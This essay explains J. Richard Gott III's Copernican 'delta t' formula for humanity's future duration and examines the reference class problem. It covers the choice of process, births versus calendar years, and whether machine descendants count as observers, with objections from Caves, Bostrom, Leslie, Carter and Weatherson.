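# The reference class problem in J. Richard Gott III's estimate of how long humanity will survive

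## How Gott's formula works and where a class must be chosen

In 1993 J. Richard Gott III, an astrophysicist at Princeton University, predicted in the journal *Nature*, with 95% confidence, that *Homo sapiens* will survive for at least another 5,100 years but less than 7.8 million. He calculated this range from our age as a species, which he put at 200,000 years, and the assumption that the present is an ordinary moment in our history, not very near its start or end. He used no other facts about humanity and did not estimate the odds of nuclear war, disease or asteroid strikes.

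Gott calls this assumption the Copernican principle, after Nicolaus Copernicus, who argued that the Earth is not at the centre of the universe. It holds that your position, in space or in time, is probably not special. In an interview that the American broadcaster PBS published online, Gott said that there are only a few special places and many ordinary ones, so you are more likely to be in an ordinary one. He uses the name "delta t argument" for inferring from something's present age how much longer it is likely to last.

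The arithmetic is easier to check than it is to decide what counts as "our history" and who counts as "us". Different answers put different numbers into the same formula. Philosophers call this difficulty the reference class problem.

### From the Berlin Wall to the human species

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott (1997) traces the idea to a summer holiday in 1969, when he visited the Berlin Wall, then eight years old. He had just graduated from Harvard and had no special knowledge of East-West relations from which to guess how long the Wall would stand. Because the timing of his visit had nothing to do with the Wall's construction or demolition, he treated the visit as a random moment in the Wall's existence.

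On that assumption, there was a 50% chance that he was seeing the Wall during the middle two quarters of its life. At the start of that period, a quarter of the Wall's life would be over and three quarters would remain, so its future would be three times as long as its past. At the end, its future would be a third as long as its past. Gott told a friend that, with 50% likelihood, the Wall would last more than two and two-thirds years but less than 24. It came down twenty years later, in November 1989. One success at even odds is very little evidence for a method, but Gott used the same reasoning in the *Nature* paper, where he raised the confidence level to 95%, which he describes as more standard in science.

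To derive the rule in general, write *past* for the time that a process has lasted so far, *future* for the time it still has to run, and *r* for the fraction of its whole duration that has already gone by:

r = past / (past + future)

If your moment of observation is equally likely to fall anywhere in the whole duration, then *r* is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. There is therefore a 95% chance that it lies in the middle 95% of that range, between 1/40 (2.5%) and 39/40 (97.5%). Rearranging the definition gives

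future / past = (1 − r) / r

This ratio is 39 at *r* = 1/40 and 1/39 at *r* = 39/40. There is a 95% chance that *r* lies between those values, and therefore that the future will last between 1/39 and 39 times as long as the past.

Gott's formula can be used at any confidence level, not only 95%. *Predicting Future Duration from Present Age* (Caves 2000), by the physicist Carlton Caves, a critic of the method, shows that for a confidence level *f*, the limits on the future duration are (1 − f)/(1 + f) and (1 + f)/(1 − f) times the past duration. Setting *f* to 0.5 gives the factors of 1/3 and 3 that Gott used for the Berlin Wall, and setting it to 0.95 gives 1/39 and 39.

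A second form of the rule is often handier. Suppose you want the chance that the process will last at least *z* more years. It will do so only if its total duration is at least past + z, which is the same as saying that *r* is no greater than past/(past + z). Since *r* is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1, the chance that it falls at or below a given fraction equals that fraction. So:

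chance of lasting at least z more years = past / (past + z)

Caves (2008), in *Predicting future duration from present age*, writes the same rule as 1/(1 + Y), where Y is the extra time measured in multiples of the present age. At Y = 1, the rule gives any process an even chance of doubling its present age.

For *Homo sapiens* the first form takes one division and one multiplication. Dividing 200,000 years by 39 gives about 5,100, and multiplying it by 39 gives 7.8 million. The second form gives the same limits, and the whole range of odds besides:

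| Further years (z) | Chance of lasting at least that long | Chance of ending sooner |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99.5% | 0.5% |
| 5,128 | 97.5% | 2.5% |
| 200,000 | 50% | 50% |
| 1 million | 16.7% | 83.3% |
| 7.8 million | 2.5% | 97.5% |

On these figures, humanity is unlikely to end soon. A 0.5% chance of ending within 1,000 years works out at roughly 0.05% for the next century, which is much lower than many people would guess from reading the news. The long-term figures are gloomier, because a future of tens of millions of years is very improbable and one of billions is even less likely.

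Gott also notes limits to the rule. For example, you could not use it at a friend's wedding to predict how long the marriage will last, because you are there to witness its beginning.

Caves has a deeper objection to the derivation itself. He accepts that if you know only that something is in progress, you should think yourself equally likely to be at any point in its life. But Gott applies the rule after learning the age, and by then the odds depend on what you already believed about how long such things last. If you know that a play will run for exactly 100 nights, *r* could be anything before you learn which night it is. Once you learn that it is the twentieth, you know that 80 nights remain, and the factor of 39 is irrelevant. In general you need a prior, which is the set of probabilities you gave to the possible durations before taking the present age into account. Gott replies with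 a vague prior, meant to express ignorance of the duration's scale, which gives the same formula.

### How the argument differs from Carter's and Leslie's

Gott also treats the prior differently from the physicist Brandon Carter and the philosopher John Leslie, whose better-known doomsday argument infers humanity's likely future from our place among all the humans who will ever live. Monton and Kierland's *How to Predict Future Duration from Present Age* explains that Carter and Leslie start with each person's own prior and shift it towards an earlier end, whereas Gott's argument fixes the prior itself and doesn't let people use their own.

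An example from *The Doomsday Argument*, a chapter of the philosopher Nick Bostrom's book *Anthropic Bias* (2002), illustrates the difference. Bostrom imagines someone who gives a 5% probability to 200 billion humans ever living and a 95% probability to 200 trillion. He puts your birth rank, your place in the order in which all humans are born, at roughly 60 billion. If you are a random human, your chance of holding that exact rank is one in 200 billion on the smaller total and one in 200 trillion on the larger, a thousand times less. Weighting the prior probabilities by those chances raises the probability of the smaller total from 5% to about 98%. A person who started by giving it only 0.1% would end at about 50%. Both people come to think an earlier end is more likely than they did before, but they still disagree about how likely it is.

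Under Gott's rule, two people who agree that our species is 200,000 years old must also agree on everything in the table above. Monton and Kierland point out that someone who saw almost no hope of intelligent life lasting more than a million years would become more optimistic after applying Gott's argument. The formula gives *Homo sapiens* a one in five chance of reaching a total of a million years (200,000 divided by 1,000,000).

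So Gott's argument removes one source of disagreement, the personal prior. That puts a great deal of weight on the single number that remains.

### The reference class problem

Flight records might show that 15% of your airline's flights arrive late, as do 25% of all flights on your route and 40% of all flights in December. Your December flight belongs to all three groups, so even if each percentage is accurate, you don't have a single figure for the chance that it will be late. Narrowing the group to your airline's December flights on that route doesn't solve the problem, because you could narrow it further by day of the week, type of aircraft and crew. If you keep going, the group shrinks to your flight alone, for which there are no records.

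This is the ordinary reference class problem. *The reference class problem is your problem too*, by the philosopher Hájek, describes it as arising whenever we want to assign a probability to something that we can classify in various ways, and the probability can change with the classification. People usually regard it as a difficulty for frequentists, who take a probability to be a frequency within some class of cases. Hájek argues that the main rival accounts of probability have versions of it too.

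His wider claim bears on Gott, whose delta t argument needs a reference class even though it uses no records of how many species have died out at what age. Calling your moment of observation random means that it is random among some set of moments, and calling yourself a random observer means that you are random among some set of observers. That set is the reference class. The formula's only input is the past duration, and to get that number somebody has to make three choices that the formula leaves open: which process to time and from what starting point, whether to measure it in years or in births, and which observers to count.

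Gott's Berlin estimate already involved a choice of process. He timed the Wall, which was eight years old, but he could have timed the division of Germany into two states, which dated from 1949 and was 20 years old. The formula gives the Wall a 29% chance of lasting another 20 years (8/28) and the division a 50% chance (20/40). These figures do not strictly contradict each other, because the end of the Wall and the end of the division are separate events. But anyone who thought the two would end together would have had to decide which age to use, and the Copernican principle would not have helped them decide.

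Even the starting point of our species is uncertain. According to Science Musings' *Astrophysicist’s apocalyptic ideas are 95% meaningless*, a column from June 1993, palaeontologists did not agree on the figure of 200,000 years, and Gott himself cited estimates from 100,000 to 250,000. Both limits of his range scale with the age, so an age of 100,000 years gives about 2,600 years to 3.9 million years more, and an age of 250,000 gives about 6,400 years to 9.75 million years. This difference hardly matters for a range as wide as Gott's, but the choice of process matters more. Gott writes of *Homo sapiens*, while Monton and Kierland describe his prediction as one about intelligent life on Earth. If intelligent life here began with our species, the two processes have the same past, and the formula gives them identical odds. But if *Homo sapiens* gave way to a descendant species that could also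 reason, intelligent life would outlast our species.

Measuring human history in years gives different results from measuring it in births because the human population has not stayed constant. Suppose an exhibition is open for ten days, with one visitor on each of the first nine days and 91 on the last. A random moment from its opening hours has a 10% chance of falling on the last day, while a random visitor has a 91% chance of having come that day. Both selections are fair and random, but the probabilities differ because most of the visitors came on one day. Human history so far is rather like that exhibition, since most people born to date have lived late in it.

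For this reason Bostrom holds that anyone applying the delta t argument to humanity must use what he calls a population clock, which advances with each birth. The 95% range then runs from 1.5 billion to 2.3 trillion further births, and converting that to years requires a guess about future population. Gott gives his range for *Homo sapiens* in years, but in the same 1997 article he counts people when he discusses space travel. He puts our chance of colonising the entire Galaxy at about one in a billion, reasoning that success would place you among the first billionth of all humans. Gott therefore uses both clocks, and the Copernican principle alone does not determine which one suits which question.

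At the Berlin Wall, the observers were tourists and the process was a concrete structure, so the two were easy to tell apart. Gott (2007), in *Longevity of the Human Spaceflight Program*, defines the end of a process as the point when it goes out of existence or when no one remains to observe it, whichever comes first. He had acknowledged in 1997 that the formula cannot predict the future of the universe, because intelligent observers emerged only long after the Big Bang and so witness only part of its history.

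When the formula is applied to humanity, the observers belong to the group they are observing, and it is much less clear who should count as one. Scientific American's *Can math predict the end of humanity?* suggests that you could include the Neanderthals, or reason as a random intelligent being if there are intelligent aliens. It also raises the question of whether humanity will have ended if our descendants turn themselves into cyborgs who no longer resemble us. The class could also be narrower. Gott describes an intelligent species as one able to reason abstractly and to ask questions such as how long it will last. Most of the people who lived in the past 200,000 years presumably never asked that question. If the class includes only those who do, then the history in which you are a random observer may be a few centuries or millennia old, and 200,000 years is the wrong number to put into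 the formula.

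## Why Gott chose Homo sapiens and intelligent observers

Gott's definition includes every human who has ever lived, whether or not they wondered about extinction. In the 1993 paper he calls a species intelligent if it is self-conscious and can reason abstractly, think about the future and create art, and he holds that *Homo sapiens* is the only species on Earth that fits. An Egyptian farmer of 2000 BC who never asked how long humanity would last still counts, because her species was able to ask. Gott can therefore use the full 200,000 years of the species' past instead of only the short period in which people have written about the question.

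### Why the clock starts with the observers

Gott can't use his formula to time anything that began before its observers did. This rules out mammals, which go back about 200 million years, and life on Earth, which goes back more than three billion, because nobody was there to observe most of that time. Gott does not apply the formula to the universe for the same reason.

If Gott's definition is right, *Homo sapiens* meets that condition, because our species and Earth's intelligent observers began at the same time. He relied on this in 2007 when he described the estimate as resting only on "our past longevity as an intelligent species". The choice also suited a method that needs no records. He told The New York Times that the formula may give the best estimate when you have little prior information, and he gave the duration of intelligent species as an example.

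The word "intelligent" also lets Gott extend the class beyond Earth. He reasons by analogy with the sizes of countries. *Copernican Reasoning About Intelligent Extraterrestrials*, a philosophical paper on arguments of this type, explains that a random person has a 95% chance of coming from a country with more than 5.8 million people, although the median country has only 5.2 million, because most people live in big countries. In the same way, a random intelligent observer probably belongs to one of the more populous intelligent species. Gott also argues that because you still live on your home planet, a significant fraction of all intelligent observers must live on theirs, and he takes this to explain why extraterrestrials have not colonised us. He could not have drawn that conclusion from a class of humans alone.

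The wider class doesn't invalidate the calculation about our own species, because once you know that you are human, you can still treat yourself as a random human. But it makes the definition of "intelligent" matter more, and Gott's is not the only one. The astrophysicist Fergus Simpson, whose work the same paper criticises, counts only populations that have colonised most of their planet and are intelligent enough to contemplate other inhabited worlds. By that definition, we would start counting humanity's past long after the first *Homo sapiens* appeared, since early humans lived only in Africa.

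### When observers of our kind began

One study Gott cited on human origins, *Mitochondrial DNA and Human Evolution* (Cann, Stoneking and Wilson, 1987), dates a shared maternal ancestor rather than the beginning of the species. The team analysed DNA from the mitochondria of 147 people. Mitochondria are structures inside cells that children inherit from their mothers, and the team traced all of the DNA to one woman who lived about 200,000 years ago, probably in Africa. She was not the first human, and other people were alive at the same time. A maternal line dies out whenever a woman leaves no daughters, so the date of the last shared maternal ancestor depends on which lines happened to survive. She could have lived well after the species began, or before it.

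The oldest fossils that researchers commonly assign to *Homo sapiens*, from Jebel Irhoud in Morocco, are about 300,000 years old. Gott cited a range of 100,000 to 250,000 years for the age of our species, but he said readers could substitute better estimates as they became available. With 300,000 years, the 95% range for our future runs from about 7,700 years to 11.7 million.

The abilities in Gott's definition are harder to date. We cannot tell from a skull whether its owner could think about the future. Art is better evidence, and pieces of engraved ochre from Blombos Cave in South Africa are up to about 100,000 years old. If our ancestors became able to make art only around then, two thirds of the history of *Homo sapiens* passed before the right kind of observer existed, and the formula should use 100,000 years as the past duration. Gott's best reply is that his definition is about ability,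 and people may have been able to make art long before they left any that lasted, because wood and hide rot. The ochre therefore gives only a minimum age for these abilities.

Neanderthals are a more serious problem for him. They used pigments, and many archaeologists think they buried some of their dead. If they were self-conscious and could reason abstractly, either those abilities evolved twice or both species inherited them from a common ancestor, who lived at least 500,000 years ago. In the second case, observers of our kind have existed for at least that long, and the range becomes roughly 12,800 to 19.5 million years.

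Gott's case for using the formula also depends on excluding the Neanderthals. He writes that we have no actuarial data (records of how long comparable things have lasted) on other intelligent species, yet in the same passage he gives the Neanderthals' lifespan as 300,000 years. These statements are consistent only if Neanderthals were not intelligent in his sense. If they were, we have one record of an intelligent species that died out, which is very little data, but enough to make his claim false.

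Carter (2011), by the Brandon Carter who first thought of the doomsday argument, multiplies the size of each population by an "anthropic quotient", which avoids a sharp line between observers and everything else. The quotient is 1 for an average adult human, presumably lower for chimpanzees and our pre-Neanderthal ancestors, and could be above 1 for superhuman extraterrestrials. If, for example, our ancestors had a quotient of 0.1 for a million years before *Homo sapiens* appeared, with a population the same size as ours, those million years would count as 100,000, and the past lifetime in Gott's estimate would be 300,000 years instead of 200,000.

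The quotients are hard to know. Carter limits them by reasoning backwards from the fact that we are human. If other creatures' share of the total were vastly greater than ours, it would be surprising to find ourselves human. That may be a sensible way to estimate the quotients, but Gott can't use it, because he needs to know who the observers are before he can estimate how long humanity will survive.

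### The intelligent lineage and its machines

In *A grim reckoning*, Gott doubts that any current discovery has secured us a billion-year future. Some people think we are in a special position because space travel, genetic engineering and computers might let us create new intelligent species, including machines, and so improve our chances of survival. Gott says that anyone who believes a discovery has already secured that future should ask why they are not one of its products, such as an intelligent machine or a genetically engineered person. He does not find it odd that we live in an age of discovery. People make discoveries, so a century with many people will probably have many discoveries, and most people live in populous centuries.

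His argument comes down to four steps:

1. You are a random member of what he calls your "intelligent lineage", which began about 200,000 years ago.
2. The lineage includes any intelligent machines and genetically engineered people who come after us.
3. If a discovery made now guarantees the lineage another billion years, almost all of its members will live after the discovery.
4. You do not live after it, which would be very unlikely if there were such a guarantee. So there probably isn't one.

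If the number of observers stayed the same from year to year, the first 200,000 years would contain about one in 5,000 of the lineage's members, and any single century about one in ten million. These are the chances of finding yourself in each period if the guarantee exists. To calculate the chance that the guarantee exists, you also need a prior. Someone with strong independent evidence for a billion-year future could accept that all four steps establish the improbability and still expect the lineage to last. Gott's vague prior doesn't include such evidence, and it gives about a 0.02% chance of another billion years.

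Gott doesn't defend including machines, which is the step most open to doubt. If machines fall outside the class, perhaps because they have no conscious experience, then a billion years of machines would add no members to it, and you should not be surprised to be human. The formula would still give a 97.5% chance that the class ends within 7.8 million years, but the class might end because machines had replaced us, or because our descendants had changed so much that they no longer belonged to it. Bostrom has pointed out that the doomsday argument in general leaves this possibility open, so it may predict a change of kind rather than extinction.

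In a passage that *The Doomsday Argument* quotes, Leslie imagines humans surviving for millions or even billions of years in a "much modified form", and he still calls them the human race. He thought that machines we would call human were unlikely to appear for centuries, but AI has advanced so quickly since then that this forecast is now weak support for any conclusion. Even a reliable forecast of when such machines will arrive would not tell us whether they belong in the reference class.

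The Berkeley physicist Bousso proposes a way to settle this in *It Is Easy To Predict The Future* (2015). He argues that we are likely to be typical of any collection of intelligent beings, provided that we define it by general criteria and don't design it to make ourselves special. He puts human and artificial minds in the same class. His rule is a good defence against excluding machines merely to escape Gott's conclusion, but it helps less against excluding them on the grounds that they lack consciousness, because consciousness is a general criterion and part of Gott's own definition. We can't determine whether machines could be conscious from either the rule or Gott's formula.

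Gott's use of the lineage also causes a difficulty that does not depend on what machines are like. He dates the species and the lineage to the same time, so the formula gives them the same chance of reaching any future date. But the lineage includes the species, so it cannot end first. If it had any chance of outliving the species, it would be more likely than the species to reach some dates, which contradicts the formula. Anyone who applies the formula to both must therefore conclude that machines or altered humans have no chance of carrying on after *Homo sapiens* has gone, and nobody could know that from the age of our species.

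Gott has to choose between timing the species and timing the lineage. If he times the lineage, the limit of 7.8 million years also covers our machine descendants, but *Homo sapiens* could disappear within 5,100 years while the lineage went on. If he times the species, he keeps his prediction about *Homo sapiens*, but his argument no longer applies to machines, because a billion years of machines would fall outside the process. His headline figures are for the species, but his reply to the optimists depends on timing the lineage.

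### Why spaceflight has its own clock

In 1993 Gott also estimated how much longer the human spaceflight programme, then 32 years old, would last. He divided and multiplied its age by 39 to get a range of 10 months to 1,248 years. In the PBS interview, when the programme was 37, he gave it between 11 months and 1,443 years. In a later text, quoted by the spaceflight website Centauri Dreams (2012), he put its age at 48 and the chance that it would end within another 48 years at 50%. The programme is now 65, so the range is about 20 months to 2,500 years.

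Gott estimates the space programme's lifetime separately because it could end while humanity survives. He cites the building of the Egyptian pyramids and the Chinese voyages of exploration under Cheng Ho as expensive projects that people abandoned. In 1997 he listed the collapse of civilisation, the loss of technology and economic decline as ways we might lose the capacity for spaceflight. Colonies on other planets would give humanity a better chance of surviving a catastrophe on Earth, but spaceflight is only a few decades old, so by his formula it will probably end much sooner than the species. He therefore concludes that we should plant a self-supporting colony on Mars while we still can.

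Gott says that the limit of 1,248 years is the total number of future years of human spaceflight, excluding any periods of inactivity, which weakens the case for hurrying. The programme could lapse for 3,000 years, start again and still be within the limit. A small total means that we should not waste the years in which we can fly, but it doesn't mean that those years must come soon.

Another doubt, raised in a reader's comment at Centauri Dreams, is that the chance of someone asking how far along spaceflight is may depend on the answer. People worry about the future of a young, expensive programme with insecure funding, but few would ask if flights to Mars were routine. If the comment is right, an article about the survival of spaceflight is more likely to appear early in the programme, so its date is not a random moment in the programme's history. Gott's example of the wedding guest has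 the same fault more obviously.

Gott also estimates our chances of colonising space by counting planets. You live on the first planet that humans have inhabited. If you are equally likely to come from the first or second half of all the planets on which humans will ever be born, there is a 50% chance that there will be at least two, which would mean we colonise another world. But someone living 100,000 years ago was also on the first planet and would have got the same 50%. The estimate doesn't depend on whether anyone has built a rocket, so it can't reflect the danger Gott warns about, that we will stop building them.

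The 1997 article, the interview and the 2007 paper contain no estimate for technological civilisation as a whole. The 2007 paper lists fourteen things whose futures Gott predicted for the *Wall Street Journal*, including *Homo sapiens*, the Internet, Christianity and Manhattan, but not civilisation or technology. In a comment on Centauri Dreams' *Odds on the Human Future* (2007), a reader applied the reasoning to the digital age, which the reader took to be as old as the space age, and objected that nobody expects it to stop within another 50 years. The formula would give only an even chance of it stopping in that time.

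## How other classes change the answer

You can apply Gott's formula to the age of anything, including any part of human history that has a beginning. The table below compares three other starting points with the origin of *Homo sapiens*.

| What you time | Age in years | 95% range for further years | Chance of ending within 1,000 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| The genus *Homo* | 2.8 million | 72,000 to 109 million | 0.04% |
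| *Homo sapiens* | 200,000 | 5,100 to 7.8 million | 0.5% |
| Settled civilisation | 10,000 | 256 to 390,000 | 9% |
| Industrial society | 250 | 6 to 9,750 | 80% |

Gott calculated only the range for *Homo sapiens*. The other rows apply his formula to rough start dates. The oldest fossil widely assigned to *Homo* is a jaw from Ledi-Geraru in Ethiopia, about 2.8 million years old. Farming villages spread through the Middle East between about 12,000 and 10,000 years ago, but the first cities appeared only within about the last 6,000 years. If civilisation began with cities rather than farming villages, its chance of ending within 1,000 years rises from 9% to 14%. James Watt's first commercial steam engines began operating in 1776, so 250 years is a convenient age for industrial society.

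The chance of an end within 1,000 years is more than two thousand times greater for industrial society than for the genus. Both estimates can be right, because humanity could lose its factories and go on farming, or stop farming and live by hunting, as it did for most of its past. But accepting both the 80% for industrial society and the 0.5% for the species implies a 79.5% chance that people will be living without industry in 1,000 years, which is a bold forecast to base only on the ages of industrial society and the species.

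Some choices of process give odds that hardly anyone would accept. In *Against the Copernicans* (2007), the philosopher Brian Weatherson points out that Australia's population had been above four million for about 100 years, so the formula gave only an even chance that it would still be above four million in another 100. The world's population passed eight billion in November 2022, so the formula now gives an even chance that it will fall below eight billion within about four years, although it is still growing by tens of millions a year.

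One reader of Weatherson's post objected that a growing population is not a stable process. Another said that the present moment is special in all of his examples, so the formula doesn't apply to them. Weatherson replied that if he knows something special about these cases, he knows something special about nearly everything, which would make the formula useless.

### One ending with two probabilities

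The genus and the species cause a worse problem. Suppose *Homo sapiens* is the last species of its genus, so that the death of the last human ends both. The age of the species gives a 50% chance that this death comes within 200,000 years (200,000/400,000), while the age of the genus gives a 7% chance (200,000/3,000,000). This time the two figures are for the same event, so they can't both be right.

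The contradiction disappears if another species of *Homo* may descend from us and outlive us, but the formula also determines how likely that is. It gives the genus a 93% chance of existing in 200,000 years and *Homo sapiens* a 50% chance. Because the genus exists whenever our species does, the 43% difference must be the chance that *Homo sapiens* will be extinct and another *Homo* species will be alive. A biologist who thought this chance was 10% would have to reject at least one of the two estimates, even though neither uses any facts about evolution.

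Gott can reject the estimate for the genus because he won't apply his method to anything that began before its observers did, and he doesn't count early members of *Homo* as intelligent. That reason doesn't apply to civilisation, which had intelligent observers from the start. Suppose you think that people will live in settlements for as long as there are people. Then civilisation and the species will end together, but Gott's method gives a 50% chance of that happening within 10,000 years based on the age of civilisation, and less than 5% based on the age of the species. Your belief about settlements may be wrong, but it is an ordinary one and shouldn't lead to a contradiction.

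Franceschi (2009), in *A Third Route to the Doomsday Argument*, finds no objective criterion for choosing among the levels of classification, from a super-genus down to a subspecies. He thinks this makes the doomsday argument less frightening, because a subspecies can die out while the wider species survives. He compares humanity to an urn of numbered balls. If all the balls are in the urn when you draw one, a low number is evidence that there are few. If someone may add more balls later, as future people may be added to humanity, a low number is no evidence of the eventual total. Franceschi sees no reason to prefer either version of the urn, so he gives each a probability of one half. He then gives an even chance that a more advanced subspecies will succeed ours, which leaves a probability of only one quarter for the frightening case, in which our subspecies dies out early without a successor.

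Franceschi's figure of one quarter depends on how he divides up the possibilities, and that division is arbitrary, like the choice of reference class it replaces. If he had listed no successor, a biological successor and a machine successor as three equally likely outcomes, the same method would have given one sixth.

### Counting births or years lived

Changing the unit of measurement affects the estimate more than most changes of process do. *The Doomsday Argument* starts from 60 billion births so far and supposes that the population levels out at 12 billion, with each person living about 80 years. That means 150 million births a year, and at that rate 60 billion births take 400 years. In the formula, humanity's age is therefore effectively 400 years instead of 200,000.

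Another 180 billion people would be born over the next 1,200 years. The chance that humanity lasts that long is 60/(60 + 180), or 25%, so the chance that it ends sooner is 75%. Counting years instead of births, as Gott does, gives a 0.6% chance that it ends in the same period.

The two estimates are further apart than their overlapping 95% ranges suggest. Converted at 150 million births a year, Bostrom's range runs from about 10 years to 15,600, while Gott's runs from 5,100 years to 7.8 million. But there is an even chance that humanity will be gone within 400 years if we count births, compared with 200,000 years if we count calendar time.

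The gap between the estimates remains even with better population figures. Scientific American uses 117 billion past births, nearly twice Bostrom's number, and the current rate of 132 million births a year. These figures give a 50% chance that the last human will be born between 295 and 2,659 years from now.

Once you settle on a forecast of future population, such as 12 billion people living for 80 years, each number of births corresponds to a date, and the two clocks give different probabilities for the same extinction. Only someone with no view about future population could defend both clocks by saying that they measure different things, since the births clock predicts a number of people and not a date. Bostrom notes that the births estimate would allow humanity to survive for millions of years if the population fell drastically or people lived much longer.

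Bostrom's upper limit, measured in births, is 2.3 trillion more people. For our species to reach Gott's upper limit of 7.8 million years without exceeding that number, births would have to average no more than about 300,000 a year, compared with 132 million now.

Gott's one-in-a-billion chance of colonising the Galaxy also comes from counting people. When he counts years instead, our species has a 2% chance of lasting ten million years. If colonisation took that long, counting years would make it look unlikely, but not practically impossible.

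Counting births has the odd effect of giving a baby who died after a week as much weight as someone who lived to 90. Carter (2011), in *Anthropic measure of hominid (and other) terrestrials*, instead counts the time people live, weighted by his anthropic quotient. The weight can vary within one life as well as between species. He expects it to be below average in very old people, because their thinking is slower, and his argument is also a reason to give infants little weight.

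Carter estimates that the people alive around the year 2000 will live about 500 billion years in total, and that *Homo sapiens* has lived about five times as much. If the future contained as many years of human life as the past, and the population stayed at six billion until a sudden end, humanity would have roughly 400 years left. Carter writes "within a century or so", which is shorter than his figures imply, although he claims only rough accuracy for them. He adds that the population might instead decline gradually, which would spread the same amount of life over a much longer period.

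His 400 years is about the same as the midpoint of Bostrom's estimate. The two should be close, because births and years lived both accumulate faster when there are more people. Switching between births and years lived changes the estimate far less than switching from either one to calendar years.

### Leslie's answer and Bostrom's reply

Leslie thinks the reference class can depend on the question you ask, so we don't need to find a single correct one. He compares the problem to drawing a ball from an urn of many colours, where it may be unclear which shades of pink count as red. To find out how many red balls there are, you decide what "red" means, classify your ball accordingly and do the calculation. Someone else can ask about red-or-pink balls and get an equally good answer to a different question. Similarly, Leslie says you may include three-armed descendants with godlike intelligence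 if you want to know about their future, or leave them out if you don't.

A reference class can be too broad or too narrow. Bostrom (1996), in *Investigations into the Doomsday Argument*, points out that you can't treat yourself as a random member of the class of humans and oak trees, because you could not have been an oak. To show how a class can be too narrow, he imagines a washing machine with a hidden timer, and a computer that picks a random moment during the wash for you to check on it. You find that it has been running for two minutes and five seconds, which is good evidence that it will stop within ten minutes or so. But if you started your clock at the two-minute mark, you would think it had been running for only five seconds, and Gott's formula would give an even chance that it would stop in the next five. The mistake is to choose the starting point based on when the inspection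 happened. Bostrom concludes that you shouldn't define the class by reference to yourself, for example as everyone born on your birthday or later.

Leslie would allow even that class. He says that the prior probability that humanity will end in the week of your birth is tiny, and that no absurd conclusion follows if you use that prior.

Bostrom replies with an example about people who know that Francis Crick and James Watson discovered the structure of DNA. Suppose you are sure that such people will exist for exactly as long as humanity does, and you think there is a 25% chance that humanity will end before 2100. The following totals are invented. If humanity ends before 2100, there will have been 70 billion humans, 7 billion of whom knew about the discovery. If it ends later, there will be another 630 billion people, all of whom know about it.

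The choice of reference class changes the probability of an early end, even with the same 25% prior. If the class is all humans, the total is ten times larger if the end comes late (700 billion instead of 70 billion). Your place among the early members is therefore ten times less likely if the end comes late, and the probability of an early end rises to 77%. If the class is only the people who know about DNA, the total is 91 times larger if the end comes late (637 billion instead of 7 billion), and the probability of an early end rises to 97%.

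Leslie could get 77% from both classes by starting from 3.5% instead of 25% for the narrower one. Bostrom objects that 3.5% isn't a prior if it was chosen to give the right answer.

You can, however, reach 3.5% legitimately if you first treat yourself as a random human and then take into account that you know about DNA. Only 10% of humans ever know about DNA if the end comes early, compared with 91% if it comes late. Your knowledge is therefore evidence for a late end, and it lowers the probability of an early one from 25% to 3.5%. If you then switch to the class of people who know about DNA, the probability goes back up to 77%.

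Leslie is right that a narrow class does no harm if you adjust the prior properly. But that adjustment requires treating yourself as a random human. If you started with all hominids, or all intelligent beings, you would adjust by a different amount and reach a different answer. Leslie's method still requires a choice of class, only at an earlier step. Gott can't use the method because his formula has no prior to adjust.

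### Counting only people who know the argument

Some people suggest counting only those who could understand the doomsday argument, or only those who have heard of it. *Reference Classes in the Doomsday Argument* (2011), a post on the forum LessWrong, objects to both ideas. The first class has no clear boundary, because whether someone could understand the argument depends on how long you are willing to spend teaching them. A Neanderthal might have managed it after several years of lessons but not after half an hour.

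It is easier to say who belongs to the class of people who have heard of the argument, but that class could end just because people lost interest in the subject, even if humanity survived. Leslie first set the argument out clearly in print in 1989, 37 years ago. If the class began then, Gott's formula gives an even chance that it will end within another 37 years.

Bostrom later proposed a still narrower class, which a reader's comment under the post describes. He imagines a machine that creates one person in cell 1 and then tosses a coin. Only if the coin lands heads does the machine create 99 more people, in cells 2 to 100. You learn that you are in cell 1. If the class is everyone the machine creates, you had only a 1% chance of being in cell 1 after heads and were certain to be there after tails, so the probability of tails rises from 50% to 99%. But if the class includes only people who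 know that they are in cell 1, it has one member however the coin lands, and the probability stays at 50%.

The same change of class would cancel the doomsday argument, because exactly one person has your birth rank whether humanity ends soon or not. Bostrom says in *Anthropic Bias* that the argument will persuade only people who already accept a class broad enough to include our distant descendants, and that nobody is rationally obliged to accept such a class.

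### Weatherson's two plays

Weatherson also tries to prove that the formula can't be right in general. Suppose play A has been running for 90 weeks and play B for 10. The formula gives A a 90% chance of still running in 10 weeks' time (90/100) and B a 50% chance (10/20). The period during which both plays are running began when B opened, so it is also 10 weeks old, and the formula gives it a 50% chance of lasting another 10.

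If B has a 50% chance of still running in 10 weeks, and there is also a 50% chance that both plays are, then B has no chance of running without A. The same is true for any number of weeks, so A can't close before B does, and the only evidence for this is that A opened first. If the two plays were independent, and A had a 90% chance of still running in 10 weeks, the chance that both would be is 45% (0.9 × 0.5), which leaves a 5% chance that B would be running without A.

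Several readers tried to rescue the formula. One argued that if you observe both plays running, you can't be seeing A at a random moment, because you have ruled out the weeks when A ran alone. The formula would then apply to B but not to A. Another answered that someone who had never heard of B could still use the formula for A, and that whether it can be used shouldn't depend on what other people are watching. He thought you could apply the formula to A and B separately but not to their overlap, because your beliefs about the two plays already determine what you should believe about the period when both are running.

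This is the better reply, and it does stop the proof. But it requires you to know which processes are basic and which combine others, which is easy with plays and much harder with human history. Dogs have lived with people for at least 15,000 years. Domestic dogs and dog-keeping are about the same age, so the formula gives them the same chance of reaching any future date, which means dogs can't outlive us. A defender of the formula can say that we shouldn't time dog-keeping because it combines dogs and people, but Gott timed human spaceflight, which combines people and rockets.

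## Gott's defence and how far it holds

Gott doesn't claim that his formula predicts better than good records do. When his *Nature* paper came out, Bill Clinton had been president of the United States for 127 days. From that number alone, the formula gave him between 3 and 4,953 more days in office. The terms of 40 earlier presidents gave a range of 72 to 4,295 days, and election dates, the two-term limit and the odds of death or resignation narrowed it to between 226 and 2,796. Clinton left 2,795 days later, so all three predictions were right, the last by a single day. Gott compares his formula to a telescope that places an X-ray source somewhere in a wide patch of sky. A sharper telescope may later narrow the patch without proving the first one wrong.

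### When there are no records

For humanity, Gott says, there is no sharper telescope, because there are no records for other intelligent species.

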